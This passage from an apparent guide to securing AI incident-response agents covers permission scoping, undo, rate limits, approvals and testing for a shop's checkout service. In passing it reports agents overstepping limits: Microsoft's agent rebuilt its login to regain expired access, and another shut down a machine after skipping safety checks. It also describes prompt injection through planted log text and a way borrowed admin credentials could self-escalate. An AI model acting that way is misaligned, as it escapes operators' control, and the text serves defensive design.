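The checks also depend on the traces, which can be incomplete. In tests against Social Network's known structure, the computed groups missed 6% of the true dependencies because the system had recorded only a sample of requests. When systems record half of all requests, fewer than half of the links between services are visible. A group that is too small is more dangerous than one that is too large. Callers missing from the traces could also keep a busy service below the threshold for draining. The shop can avoid this for checkout by always draining it.

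Even with accurate data, a restart can be the wrong repair. It won't speed up a slow payment provider, and it only delays the failure caused by a leak. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look after a system over a long period, one agent spent 44 of its 46 actions on faults it never repaired, and another spent 28 of 30. The actions often targeted the faulty service but still achieved nothing. Typed actions can't prevent this, because they limit what an agent can do without improving its diagnosis.

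### Undo and retry in STRATUS

STRATUS, which Chen and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, gives its repair agent far more freedom than seven typed actions would. It has separate agents for detecting faults, diagnosing them, repairing them and undoing failed repairs. The repair agent describes an action in ordinary language, and a tool translates the description into Kubernetes commands. Filters block some destructive commands, but safety depends mainly on reversing changes that make things worse.

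Chen and colleagues call their rule transactional no-regression. Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and STRATUS compares the severity of the failure before and after. The severity μ of a state s is

μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|,

where |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service commitments, |L| the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w reflect how much each one matters. STRATUS keeps the repair only if

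μ(after) ≤ μ(before).

Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state. Severity measured between repairs then cannot rise above its starting level, provided only one agent makes changes at a time and undo restores the earlier state exactly.

Suppose the weights are 1, 3 and 5. When checkout leaks, three alerts and one broken commitment give a severity of 6. A restart clears all but one alert, severity falls to 1, and STRATUS keeps the change, although the leak has already begun again. When the payment provider is slow, a restart leaves the severity at 6, and STRATUS would keep that change too, since the rule only forbids increasing severity. A separate check would find the alert still active, and STRATUS would try another repair. By then the restart has already interrupted customers, which the formula doesn't count.

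The rule also doesn't account for what happens during a repair. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the agent scales a service to zero, changes it and scales it back to three copies. Severity goes from 15 to 22 to 11, but the rule compares only the 15 and the 11. On checkout, this repair would cause an outage while no copies were running, which the shop's ban on scaling to zero would prevent.

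Undoing failed changes made a large difference on AIOpsLab's 13 repair tasks. STRATUS with GPT-4o solved 69% of them, compared with 46% for the best competing agent. However, STRATUS took about 13.5 minutes per problem on average, compared with under four minutes for the competitor.

On ITBench, another benchmark, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, and it did just as well without undo. In eight of the 18, restarting the failing pods happened to remove the fault that the benchmark had injected. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarts may not fix real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting. The result is therefore weak evidence about repair, and the evidence that undo helps comes only from 13 tasks outside ITBench.

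#### What undo cannot reverse

STRATUS records each change on a stack with the state it replaced, and undoes the changes in reverse order. This works well for Kubernetes, since restoring an object's recorded state is enough to return the cluster to that state. STRATUS also rejects changes it can't reverse or converts them into reversible ones, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

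Chen and colleagues say that perfect undo isn't possible for everything, and that application-specific state and interactions with outside systems are difficult cases. In the shop, undo can restore checkout's old settings, but it can't unsend a confirmation email, refund a second charge or recover what a deleted pod held in memory.

A repair that changes several systems is even harder to reverse. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier that every system records with the task's changes. Software could then reverse the whole task by restoring saved versions in systems that keep them and running compensating actions in the others.

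Undoing a repair can also erase someone else's work. If an engineer corrects a checkout setting while the agent's repair is running, restoring the earlier state removes the correction. The lock in STRATUS covers only STRATUS's agents, not engineers or deployment tools. Before undoing anything, the shop's program should confirm that checkout is still as the agent left it, and call a person if it isn't.

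### Why one test found no difference in damage

*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, September 2026), a pilot study, also compared raw commands with typed requests, but for agents that configure computer networks. Several customers (tenants) shared an emulated network of about 25 nodes, and the agents had to add or change one tenant's service without damaging anyone else's. Agents with raw access entered commands on the network devices, while agents with typed access requested a service, and software made the whole change, checked it and reversed it if it failed.

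The typed interface was more reliable. On a change to a live tenant with 25 sites, the agent with raw access failed in all six runs and the agent with typed access succeeded in all six (p = 0.031). The typed runs used about 42,000 tokens each and the raw runs about 375,000, although the raw figure comes from runs that reached their step limit without finishing. On a simpler task with faults injected into the network, the agent with typed access succeeded in all four runs and the agent with raw access succeeded in none.

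Agents did no damage to other tenants at any level. Those with raw access did none in 30 runs across the three tests, while Bindschaedler's agents with raw tools did harm in 27 of 30.

The two findings are compatible because a mistake could spread in one test system but not in the other. Each tenant in the network had its own routing tables, so a bad command for one couldn't affect another, and agents that got stuck tended to give up. In Social Network, the services call each other, so restarting one slows its callers. The studies also measured different things. Bracciale and colleagues counted damage to other tenants' services, while Bindschaedler counted any lasting drop in performance after the agent acted.

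Typed actions add no protection where the system already confines the damage. Bracciale and colleagues expect a difference on services with shared state, such as a firewall whose rules serve every tenant. Their data can't rule out rare damage, since 30 runs without damage are compatible with a true damage rate of nearly 10%. The data also don't show which part of the typed interface made it more reliable, because the request format, the automatic reversal and a separate control channel all changed together.

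Checkout is more like Social Network because 24 services depend on it. Giving it its own namespace protects unrelated services from an agent's mistakes, but stopping checkout still disrupts the services that call it. The shop therefore needs the typed restart and the drain as well as isolation.

### Limits on rate, targets and repetition

A restart that passes every check may still do harm if the agent repeats it. Podala Narasimha lists repeated restarting and rescaling among the threats to agents on Kubernetes and notes that a feedback loop can cause harm without an attacker. The recommended controls include rate limits and circuit breakers, which stop the agent after repeated failures.

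Existing systems set different limits. Bindschaedler's system restarts at most five services at a time. Habibi and Leon-Garcia limit each action to one extra copy, a tenth of a processor or one evicted pod, and reject a plan if the same action is under way on the same target. Their checks rejected one of 78 recorded proposals from Claude models, a proposal to add three copies. They also rejected all 11 deliberately bad inputs, including a request for 99 copies. A person or a test script still had to approve every change in these experiments.

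The shop's limits should follow from how long a restart takes and how much it helps. Checkout has eight pods, and the program replaces two at a time. Each pair needs up to 60 seconds to finish its payments, and its replacements need about 30 seconds to start, so a full restart takes up to six minutes. Suppose the leak fills memory again after 40 minutes. Two restarts then buy about 80 minutes, which should be enough time for an engineer to take over. A third would mostly hide the fact that nobody has. The numbers below are examples based on these figures:

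| Limit | Value for checkout | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Services per change | One | A mistake spreading to other services |
| Pods out of use at once | Two of eight | A restart that becomes an outage |
| Changes in progress | One | A restart colliding with a rollback |
| Restarts per incident | Two, at least 15 minutes apart | A restart loop |
| Restarts per day | Four | An outsider triggering one incident after another |
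| Copies added per change | Three, up to 12 in total | A sudden load on the database |
| Changes without improvement | Two, then a person decides | Repairs based on a wrong diagnosis |
| Refused proposals | Three, then a person decides | An agent searching for a gap in the rules |

The limit is daily because the customer who submits malformed addresses can trigger a new alert whenever the last incident closes, and each new incident would reset a per-incident limit. The 15-minute gap between restarts gives the metrics reader at least nine minutes to check whether the last restart helped.

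The trusted program has to keep these counts, because an agent may lose track when its software shortens a long conversation. It should count changes by service, so that all agents share one allowance for restarting each service. Returning checkout to its recorded state shouldn't count, or an agent that had reached the limit couldn't undo its last mistake.

Tight limits also prevent some successful repairs. In more than 30% of the AIOpsLab repair problems, STRATUS retried at least five times. But more attempts don't help by themselves. The most active method in *SRE-Marathon* took 179 actions, and four of them reached a fault that it later repaired. Retrying worked in STRATUS when each attempt started from a restored state, on test clusters where a failed attempt didn't interrupt service for real customers. The shop could get some of the same benefit by letting the remediation agent try repairs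 on a copy of checkout and applying the strict limits only to the live service.

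## Approvals and temporary permissions during an incident

The limits on checkout leave some decisions to a person, for example after two changes that haven't helped. They also let the remediation agent keep its permission to roll back checkout for as long as the incident is open, although a rollback takes one call. An approval can address both issues if it grants a permission that covers one action and then expires. With standing access, by contrast, an account holds a permission whether or not it is using it.

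### One rollback, from request to expiry

Suppose the leak arrived with release 47 of checkout, and release 46 is on the approved list. Outside an approved change, the remediation agent can only list checkout's pods. A rollback could then go like this:

1. The remediation agent asks for a rollback to release 46 and attaches the numbers of two stored findings, one from the metrics reader and one from the change-history reader.
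2. The trusted program that makes the shop's changes tries the request as a dry run. Kubernetes checks the change and returns the result without saving it.
3. The program assesses the risk from the change itself, its target, the evidence and whatever else is happening to checkout.
4. A written rule approves the request, or an engineer does.
5. The program obtains a credential for one patch to the checkout deployment.
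6. It makes the patch. The credential then stops working, as it would after five minutes without use.
7. The metrics reader reports whether memory use and response times have recovered.

An engineer who has to decide at step 4 might see this:

```
change       checkout, release 47 -> 46
evidence     metrics-12: memory climbing since 14:02
             changes-3:  release 47 went live at 13:58
dry run      accepted; only the image changes
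effect       8 pods replaced, 2 at a time
also undone  1 security fix in release 47
if worse     return to release 47
expires      after one use, or at 14:25
```

The program fills in every line from its own records. Parkinson and colleagues recommend this because planted text may control the agent's own explanation.

The "also undone" line addresses a problem that *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes at Google. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live services running.) When many changes go out in quick succession, returning to the last good version can also remove later bug fixes and security patches. The program can find these in the release history, but neither the "also undone" line nor the dry run shows whether release 46 will work with today's data.

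In August 2026, Microsoft described a strict form of the short-lived credential in an account of how it rebuilt its Azure SRE Agent. A proxy outside the agent's sandbox holds the real credential, as in Anthropic's deployment guide, and the tools inside get a placeholder that works for a single call, limited to one destination and one operation. With the same arrangement, a hijacked remediation agent at the shop would have no real credential to steal and would need a new approval for another rollback.

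When a temporary permission expires, an agent may try to regain access in a way nobody intended. In an early test of Microsoft's agent, a short-lived GitHub token ran out. The agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for reuse. Although a person completed the login, it gave the agent access it was never meant to have. The shop's agents need a proper way to ask for more time, and its engineers need to know that genuine requests come only that way.

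When approving the rollback to release 46, the engineer should also approve a return to release 47. Otherwise, if release 46 makes things worse, checkout stays broken while the program waits for another approval. The program can hold this permission to undo the rollback for about 15 minutes, and the agent can use it once.

### Google's autonomy levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues set out what Google requires of agents that work on its production systems. Each agent has its own identity, separate from any person's, so Google can reserve some actions for people and trace each action an agent takes to that agent. Agents must get permissions on demand instead of holding standing access as their developers do. Every system that agents can change must offer a dry run. Agents also have their own rate limits, and people must be able to interrupt anything an agent does.

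How much an agent decides for itself depends on its autonomy level:

| Level | Investigates | Approves the change | Carries it out | Works through incidents that need several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software, in well-defined cases | Software | Person |
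| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software |

Agents that make changes start at L2. They move up for particular kinds of incident once they have a sustained record of success on past incidents for which experts have confirmed the right fix. A proposal counts as correct only if it matches the exact parameters, such as the program and the version. For example, "roll back checkout to release 46" could pass, but "roll back checkout" would fail because it doesn't specify the version.

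AI Operator, the agent that responds first to Google's alerts, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. It can't change production directly. It sends each request to a separate service, Actus, which turns the request into a concrete plan, does a dry run, and confirms that the incident is open and that no other action conflicts with the plan.

Actus also lowers an L3 request from AI Operator to L2 and sends it to an engineer if the risk score is high or production looks abnormal. Google gives the example of moving traffic away from one group of machines, which may be safe on a normal day but dangerous during a regional peak. Similarly, the shop could let a rule approve a restart of checkout on a quiet morning but require a person's approval during a big sale.

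Google has a "Red Button" for large outages, which lets engineers pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission everywhere at once. A pause can leave a change that takes several steps half done. For example, if someone stops the shop's program after it has drained two checkout pods, those pods stay out of use, so the stop control should let the program finish or reverse the step it has started.

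All of this comes from Google's own account. Google says AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents and shows one example of a wrong diagnosis, but it doesn't report how often the agent's changes were wrong, how often Actus lowered a level, or how often engineers rejected a proposal. The design is still worth copying because most of its parts are ordinary software that any team can build and check for itself.

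### Borrowing an administrator's permissions

Azure SRE Agent separates the people who ask for a change from those who approve it. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* defines four roles:

| Role | Can | Can't |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | View conversations, logs and incidents | Ask the agent for anything |
| Standard User | Chat, run diagnostics, request actions | Approve actions |
| Author | Create custom agents and response plans | Chat or approve actions |
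| Administrator | Request and approve actions, manage connections | – |

An administrator can request a change and approve it alone, so the roles don't guarantee a second pair of eyes.

In Review mode the agent waits for approval before it changes Azure infrastructure, and in Autonomous mode it acts and reports afterwards. New agents start in Review mode, which Microsoft recommends for production incidents, but incident response plans default to Autonomous. Authors can write these plans but can't approve a restart, so an Author can apparently create a plan under which restarts need no approval. Microsoft documents a cap on this for Standard Users who create scheduled tasks through the API, but mentions none for response plans.

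According to Microsoft's *Tool access policies*, any user can add a rule that allows a tool within one conversation, and the tool then runs immediately, even in Review mode. This saves time for an on-call engineer who has already checked a command, but it weakens the principle that only administrators approve. An administrator can prevent this by denying the tool in a global rule, which a rule for one conversation can't override.

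Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* describes two starting permission levels for the agent's own account. At the Privileged level, the agent can change resources of the types it finds in the resource groups it manages. At the Reader level, it mostly can't change resources, but it can still close alerts and edit monitoring settings across the whole subscription.

When the agent's own account isn't allowed to do something, the agent can ask to use a person's permissions:

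1. The agent tries the command with its own account, and Azure refuses.
2. The agent explains the refusal, and the button for the user changes from "Approve action" to "Grant permissions".
3. An administrator clicks the button.
4. The agent runs the command again with the administrator's credentials.
5. The result names the administrator who granted the permission.

#### What this does to least privilege

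The feature supports least privilege in one respect. A team can keep the agent at the Reader level and still let it restart a service occasionally, without a permanent right to do so. Each use needs a person who holds the permission, and the result records who that was.

To restart one app, the agent borrows an administrator's authority, although it needs permission only for that restart. The prompt gives the scope as a whole API, such as Azure's management interface, and doesn't mention the app. Microsoft blocks deletions and every command for its password store, but it allows a command that assigns roles. An agent with a suitable administrator's credentials could use that command to give its own account lasting permissions.

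Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about how long the agent can use an administrator's permissions. *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* states that the agent doesn't retain them and returns to its own account after the operation. *Agent Permissions* states that the system stores the token with the approval record and, in a deep investigation, reuses it for every operation in that task. If the system does reuse the token, an administrator who approves one command also lends their permissions to commands the agent hasn't yet chosen, and the agent may read planted text before it chooses them.

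When the agent is refused permission to restart a service, the prompt also lets whoever is awake reconsider a decision that someone made in advance. In its August account, Microsoft states that an agent must never widen the authority of the person it works for. Borrowed credentials follow that rule, because the administrator could have run the command personally. But they still give the agent far more power than its task requires, much as Kiro had when it worked with an engineer's role.

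The shop can keep the approval prompt but change what approval grants. When the engineer approves, the token service should issue a token that names both the engineer and the remediation agent and allows only one change to checkout. At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft gave the agent its own identity in Entra, its directory of accounts. This should help distinguish the agent's actions from people's, but it doesn't narrow the permissions of a borrowed token. Microsoft also showed a debugging session that uses the developer's identity. It requests permission before reading anything, can't change resources and runs in a sandbox that Azure deletes afterwards. Borrowing the developer's identity is much less risky there because a misled agent could at worst reveal information.

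### What the checks prevent and how long they take

Patel built an on-call assistant for Prime Video at Amazon and noticed that its log showed each proposed action running a few hundred milliseconds later, with nothing in between. Patel's answer was GIRA, the Guarded Incident Response Agent, which puts five gates in that gap:

- The policy gate applies rules about what the agent may do at all.
- The schema gate checks the parameters of the call.
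- The risk gate scores the action against a budget for the run. Restarting a machine scores 7, and deleting customer data in bulk scores 10.
- The injection gate runs a classifier over the text that the agent has read.
- The escalation gate sends whatever remains above a set risk to a person.

A gate can block a call, turn it into a dry run or pass it to a reviewer. *Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response* (2026), Patel's workshop paper, reports 2,250 simulated runs with five incidents, four kinds of planted instruction and nine versions of the agent:

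| Measure | No gates | Policy and schema gates only | All five gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which injected commands ran | 0.640 | 0.040 | 0.000 |
| Blast radius score | 0.736 | – | 0.145 |
| Steps to mitigate the incident | 2.4 | – | 4.7 |

In these runs, Patel used a scripted mock planner instead of a language model, so that differences between versions would come from the gates alone. The 0.640 is therefore not an estimate of how often a real model obeys planted text. The 0.000 depends partly on a classifier, and in LogJack the commercial classifiers missed nearly every attack written in the style of a log. The middle column is probably the most transferable result. Some instructions hidden in tool output led to calls that the rules allowed and whose parameters were valid, and a planted line could cause a checkout restart in the same way.

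The full set of gates nearly doubled the number of steps in the simulator, but those steps don't measure real time. The fixed checks on typed actions take a fraction of a second, so the real delay depends mostly on how fast a person answers an approval request.

#### When waiting costs more than it saves

Asking for approval is worth the delay if

p × c × H > D,

where p is the chance that the agent's proposal is wrong, c is the chance that the reviewer notices, H is the harm a wrong change would do, and D is the harm done by waiting. Suppose the leak costs the shop 20 orders a minute, and a wrong rollback would cost 2,000 orders before anyone corrected it. If one proposal in ten is wrong and reviewers catch half of those, approval saves 100 orders on average. An engineer who is already watching and answers in two minutes costs 40 orders, so the shop should ask. Waking someone takes ten minutes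 and costs 200, so it shouldn't. For a change that nobody can reverse, H is so large that a person should nearly always decide.

The numbers are invented, but they show that the case for approval depends on c, which is low when reviewers are tired. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. Those requests may have been fine, or people may have stopped reading them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect "reviewer fatigue and rubber-stamping" if engineers try to check every line of four to ten times as much code. They are writing about code review, but an engineer who gets the twentieth restart request of the night is in much the same position.

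An overly narrow scope can also lead to an overly broad one. When repeated refusals stop an agent from making progress, Parkinson and colleagues expect people to approve large increases in its authority to get it moving. At the shop, an engineer might give the remediation agent an administrator's role after the third refusal during an outage and forget to remove it. Unused access does accumulate in practice. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed.

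Still, there is some evidence for slowing agents down. *OpenSec* (2026) simulates security incidents in which agents try to contain threats and sometimes contain something harmless. GPT-5.2 first acted at step 4.1 on average, about a quarter of the way through, and had a false positive rate of 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until step 10.6 and had the lowest rate of the models tested. Both are older models, and comparing models can't show that waiting caused the better result, but the difference is a reason not to treat speed as a benefit in itself.

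Also, not all of the time saved depends on permission to make changes. Google found in A/B tests that showing engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause shortened the time to mitigate by 10%. Dashboards that gather the evidence for each incident cut that time by about 44% on the incidents they cover. The shop could get much of that benefit from its three readers alone.

### Pre-approved changes

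A team can make some decisions before the incident, when nobody is tired and no orders are failing. For checkout, the rules might look like this:

| Change | Who decides | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Add up to three copies | Rule | No more than 12 in total |
| Restart | Rule | Memory use has risen, no sale or rollout is under way, and restarts remain in the allowance |
| Restart when a condition fails | Engineer | The request shows which condition failed |
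| Roll back to an approved release | Engineer at first, later a rule | The agent has named the right release in enough past incidents |
| Anything outside the agent's role | Engineer | The engineer makes the change personally |

Microsoft suggests a simpler approach, in which a team starts in Review mode, watches for two to four weeks, and then switches the patterns it always approves to Autonomous. But a tired team also approves everything, so Google's method is the better test. It measures whether the agent was right by comparing its proposals with fixes that experts have confirmed.

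In Microsoft's sample incident, the agent proposes restarting a service whose memory use has been climbing for two hours, and cites as evidence that a restart fixed the same problem once before. The restart brings memory use down, and the agent marks the incident as resolved. A reviewer would have good reason to approve each restart. But a service that keeps filling its memory probably has a leak, and making the restart automatic could hide it for months.

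The conditions must also apply when a check fails to run. Microsoft reports that it told its agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. Once, the logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because a similar case in its memory had turned out well. At the shop, ordinary code should run the checks, treat a missing result as a failure, and send it to an engineer.

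Microsoft is building an independent guard that scores each change by its operation, target and evidence, and lets low-risk changes through. Microsoft calls the guard the least settled part of its design.

### Emergency access with later review

Some incidents need a permission that nobody planned for. Emergency access, often called "break glass", grants it immediately and postpones review until afterwards. Azure's nearest equivalent is a hook, a custom check that only an administrator can create. A hook can let a tool run even if a global rule denies it, and the system logs every such override.

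At the shop, emergency access should go to the engineer, without changing the remediation agent's scope. The engineer's own account gets wider permissions on checkout for one hour, a second person gets a message about it, and the team reviews how the access was used on the next working day. If the agent also needs one extra action, the engineer can approve only that action. Emergency access must still work when the gateway or the token service has failed, so the shop needs a sealed credential that depends on neither.

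The review should also check whether the normal scopes were wrong. Parkinson and colleagues propose counting how often an agent needs the same extra permission. If an agent needed it in, say, three of the last ten incidents, the owner considers making it permanent. The owner also considers removing any permission that nobody has used for a while. Frequent need shows that a permission is useful, but not that it is safe to hold all the time.

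### Permissions that change with each step

An agent's permissions can also change with each step of its work. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend that one component write a plan and another carry it out with only the tools that the current step requires. Text that the agent reads while carrying out the plan can't add steps, because the plan is already written. This suits the shop's investigation, which runs much the same way each time. The repair is harder to plan in advance because it depends on what the investigation finds, and letting the system revise the plan after reading the logs removes much of the protection.

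*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a method that shows an agent a risky tool only when the tool is a necessary next step towards the goal and a trusted source has supplied evidence that authorises it. For checkout, the rollback tool would stay hidden until the release history showed a recent release and an engineer or a rule had approved the change. In the paper's tests, which included seven commercially hosted models, no risky tool appeared without authorisation, and the agents still finished tasks that needed one. The defence collapsed when planted text could forge the evidence, so an agent's report can't count as evidence. The method also doesn't stop an agent from choosing the wrong release once the tool is visible.

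Parkinson and colleagues go further and put a price on authority. The agent has a small permanent scope and borrows anything more on a lease. Each kind of operation has a weight w, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and the longest lease is

60 minutes ÷ w,

so a write permission lasts 20 minutes at most. While the agent holds extra permissions, they use up a budget that refills slowly. They cost more when the agent has also read untrusted text or private data. In the paper's example, an agent fixing a failing build reads code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then holds write access for six minutes at 14 units. That comes to 93 units, against 240 for taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start. The agent can see the prices, so it has a reason to give permissions back early.

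Nobody has yet tested whether models respond to the prices in this proposal. The proposal also has a weakness that matters more in incident response than elsewhere. An attacker who gets an agent to spend its budget can block the real repair, and may want the longer outage that results. Requests that the budget can't cover go to the owner, so the shop would be back to waiting for a person.

### Whether a person should approve every change

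American officials disagreed publicly in October 2026 about how much human involvement AI agents need. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, wanted a person "always" in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, who leads a security team at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep someone involved at every step after staff cuts. Rojas would rather let the tools work and report back, with few privileges and constant monitoring, and would not give an agent a staff member's own access. They were discussing AI agents in government generally, but operations teams face the same choice during an incident.

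The best argument for requiring constant human approval is that models still make mistakes nobody predicted, such as shutting down a machine after completing only three of five checks. A person may notice that something is odd even when no rule covers it. Approval also makes someone accountable for the change.

Microsoft argues against requiring a person to approve every meaningful action, because that person is still operating the system "one click at a time". An agent can make hundreds of calls in one incident and change its plan between any two of them, so approving only the plan leaves the agent's later actions unchecked. Yet in August Microsoft said its own production rule requires approval for every change, leaves reading unrestricted and blocks deletion. The company considers that rule safe but crude, because it treats restarting a test machine the same as restarting a critical one.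 Google has gone further and already lets AI Operator act alone on minor incidents.

These positions differ mainly on how often reviewers catch a wrong proposal and how reliably software can tell a minor change from a dangerous one. Neither company has published figures on either. Microsoft reports that its agents have mitigated more than 35,000 incidents in its own services, but it doesn't say how many of the fixes a person approved or how many proposals a person rejected. Until the shop has such figures for its own agents, it could reasonably start by requiring approval for rollbacks and allowing automatic restarts within tight limits, because a needless restart interrupts some payments while a rollback to the wrong release can stop all of them.

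## Testing and auditing the permissions

The shop has to test the limits itself, and the simplest one to test is that the log reader can't restart checkout. Having the log reader attempt the restart is a better test than checking that its role lacks permission to patch the deployment. Checking the role would miss other roles bound to the same account, other systems that can restart checkout, and credentials left in files.

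### Testing the credential without a model

The test sends Kubernetes a restart request that carries the log reader's token. It needs no model, because Kubernetes decides from the credential, whoever sends it:

```
curl -X PATCH --cacert ca.crt \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer $LOG_READER_TOKEN" \
  -H "Content-Type: application/merge-patch+json" \
  -d '{"spec":{"template":{"metadata":{"annotations":{"test":"1"}}}}}' \
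  "$API/apis/apps/v1/namespaces/shop/deployments/checkout?dryRun=All"
```

The request adds an annotation to the pod template, as the standard restart does, and "dryRun=All" makes it a dry run. A dry run needs the same permission as the real change but saves nothing, so the shop can run this test in production. The test passes if the server returns status 403 and a message that the account "log-reader" cannot patch deployments in "shop".

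Other failures can look like a refusal. Status 401 means Kubernetes didn't accept the token, perhaps because it had expired, and a timeout means no answer came back. A test script that counts every error as a refusal would pass in both cases. Kubernetes also checks permission before it looks for the object, so a request with a misspelled deployment name can return 403 too. The standard command-line tool reads a deployment before patching it. The log reader can't read deployments, so the tool would stop there without attempting the patch.

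The script then tests all 60 combinations of agent and operation. Nine should succeed and 51 should be refused. The nine successes show that the tokens work and that requests reach the right systems. Three of them change checkout, so they need a test incident and a test approval. Each of the nine also needs to be tested with requests just outside its limits, such as 61 minutes of logs, zero or 13 copies, or a release that isn't on the approved list.

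After the test incident closes, the script resends the same 60 requests through the gateway with the same tokens, and the gateway should refuse them all. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar test, in which a user grants an hour of database access and withdraws it after 45 minutes. Queries made before the withdrawal must succeed, and a query at minute 50 must fail even if the agent has kept its credentials. The test must also cover a query that is already running when the user withdraws access.

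Next, the script uses the log reader's token to try the other ways of restarting checkout: deleting pods, running a command in the container, scaling, editing configuration and pushing to the deployment repository. Some of these have no dry run, so the script should try those in a copy of production. An administrator's account should make the same requests there to confirm that each one restarts checkout.

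The script should also run from inside the log reader's pod and look for files, environment variables and network routes that the role doesn't cover. A search like this on PocketOS's machine could have found the token the coding agent used.

The shop should repeat the tests after every change to roles, tools or agent software, and block a release if any result differs from the table. Cluster upgrades and new add-ons can change what a role allows, and administrators sometimes edit roles by hand, so a nightly run is worthwhile too. Surapani and colleagues warn that a tool's code can drift from its published description. Comparing each tool's definition and code with stored hashes shows when either has changed.

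The test script needs tokens for all five agents, which makes it as powerful as the shared account the shop is trying to avoid. It should run where no agent can reach it and use tokens that expire within minutes.

### Testing the agents with planted text

To test what happens when the log reader recommends a restart and the remediation agent carries it out, the tester runs all five agents on a copy of the checkout service, with the same models, instructions and roles as in production. Checking that a request is refused doesn't test this interaction. The copy should contain invented customers and no production credentials. The tester submits hostile text through the address form so that it reaches the agents in checkout's normal log format.

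Four situations cover the main risks:

| Situation | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Checkout leaks memory | Roll back to the approved release |
| The payment provider is slow | Leave checkout running and call an engineer |
| Checkout leaks, and planted text recommends an old release with a security hole | Roll back to the approved release |
| Nothing is broken, and planted text recommends a restart | Change nothing |

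For each run, the tester records what the agents changed, what they tried to change and what the gateway or Kubernetes refused. A run can end well because the model ignored the planted text or because Kubernetes refused the call, and the final state of checkout looks the same in both cases. Only the refusal would still protect the shop if it switched to a model more likely to follow planted instructions.

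Turning off one protection at a time shows which ones the result depends on. Podala Narasimha calls for a Kubernetes benchmark that does this and measures both successful attacks and useful work. Narasimha considers it the most important next step for the field. Until one exists, each team has to write its own attacks, and teams tend to write attacks they have already thought of defending against.

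### What zero failures can show

In LogJack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied no planted command in 160 trials. This doesn't mean that it never would. If the true failure rate per trial is p, the chance of 160 trials without a failure is (1 − p)¹⁶⁰. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the rate at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

(1 − p)¹⁶⁰ = 0.025

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/160) ≈ 0.023

So the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%. At that rate, the log reader would fail about 23 times in 1,000 encounters with hostile text.

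| Trials, none of which failed | Highest compatible rate | Failures in 1,000 exposures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10.9% | 109 |
| 160 | 2.3% | 23 |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 4 |
| 3,700 | 0.1% | 1 |

The first row matters for LogJack because its 160 trials used 32 texts five times each. If a model always responds the same way to the same text, the repeats add no information and the limit is 10.9%. The correct limit is probably between 10.9% and the limit for 160 independent trials.

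The calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones. An attacker can try many wordings and keep the one that works, so the rate in practice could be higher than in any row. Surapani and colleagues similarly argue that a filter that lets a few percent of attacks through may be acceptable for the quality of a text, but not for an action that nobody can reverse.

A refusal from Kubernetes is a different kind of evidence from a model's refusal. Kubernetes compares the request with the account's roles and gives the same answer every time unless someone changes the roles or the software, so sending the same request 160 times adds almost nothing to sending it once. The remaining uncertainty comes from untested routes, changes since the last test and flaws in Kubernetes itself, such as the "read" permission that allowed commands. Testing new routes and repeating tests over time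 reduce this uncertainty, but more trials with a model don't.

### SREGym and InfraBench

Two public benchmarks let a team test incident-response agents without building every fault itself. In SREGym, an agent that can run any Kubernetes command submits a diagnosis and then a repair. A language model grades the diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions, and a program checks the repair against the state of the system. Clark and colleagues also measure time and tokens, but they don't score permissions, so an agent that repairs a service with an administrator's account gets the same mark as one that does so with only a narrow role.

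The shop could still use SREGym to estimate how much narrow permissions reduce its agents' ability to repair problems. SREGym lets agents connect directly to the Kubernetes API, so the shop could give its agents matching narrow accounts on the test applications, run the problems, and then run them again with unrestricted commands. The narrow agents will probably repair fewer problems, because the faults SREGym injects include a wrong network port and a failing disk, which a restart, a rollback or extra copies won't normally fix. For those, the shop would want the agent to stop and hand over to an engineer, and it would have to score those handovers itself.

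In SREGym, unrelated disturbances lowered the diagnosis rate of every agent tested. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. Such disturbances are useful for testing the shop's rule that a change needs evidence from more than one reader, because they can mislead one reader even when there is no attacker.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 12 tasks, such as recovering a database or removing a dead node from a cluster. The agents had root access, the highest level of permission on a machine. The checks look beyond the first repair:

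| What the check covers | Share passed |
|---|---|
| The service works again | 91.5% |
| The repair survives a restart or a reapplied configuration | 80.9% |
| The agent left no stale settings or open incident records | 38.9% |

Only two tasks supplied the cleanup checks, so the 38.9% figure is weak evidence about agents in general. Still, it gives the shop a reason to check after each test incident whether temporary accounts, approvals and test pods are gone.

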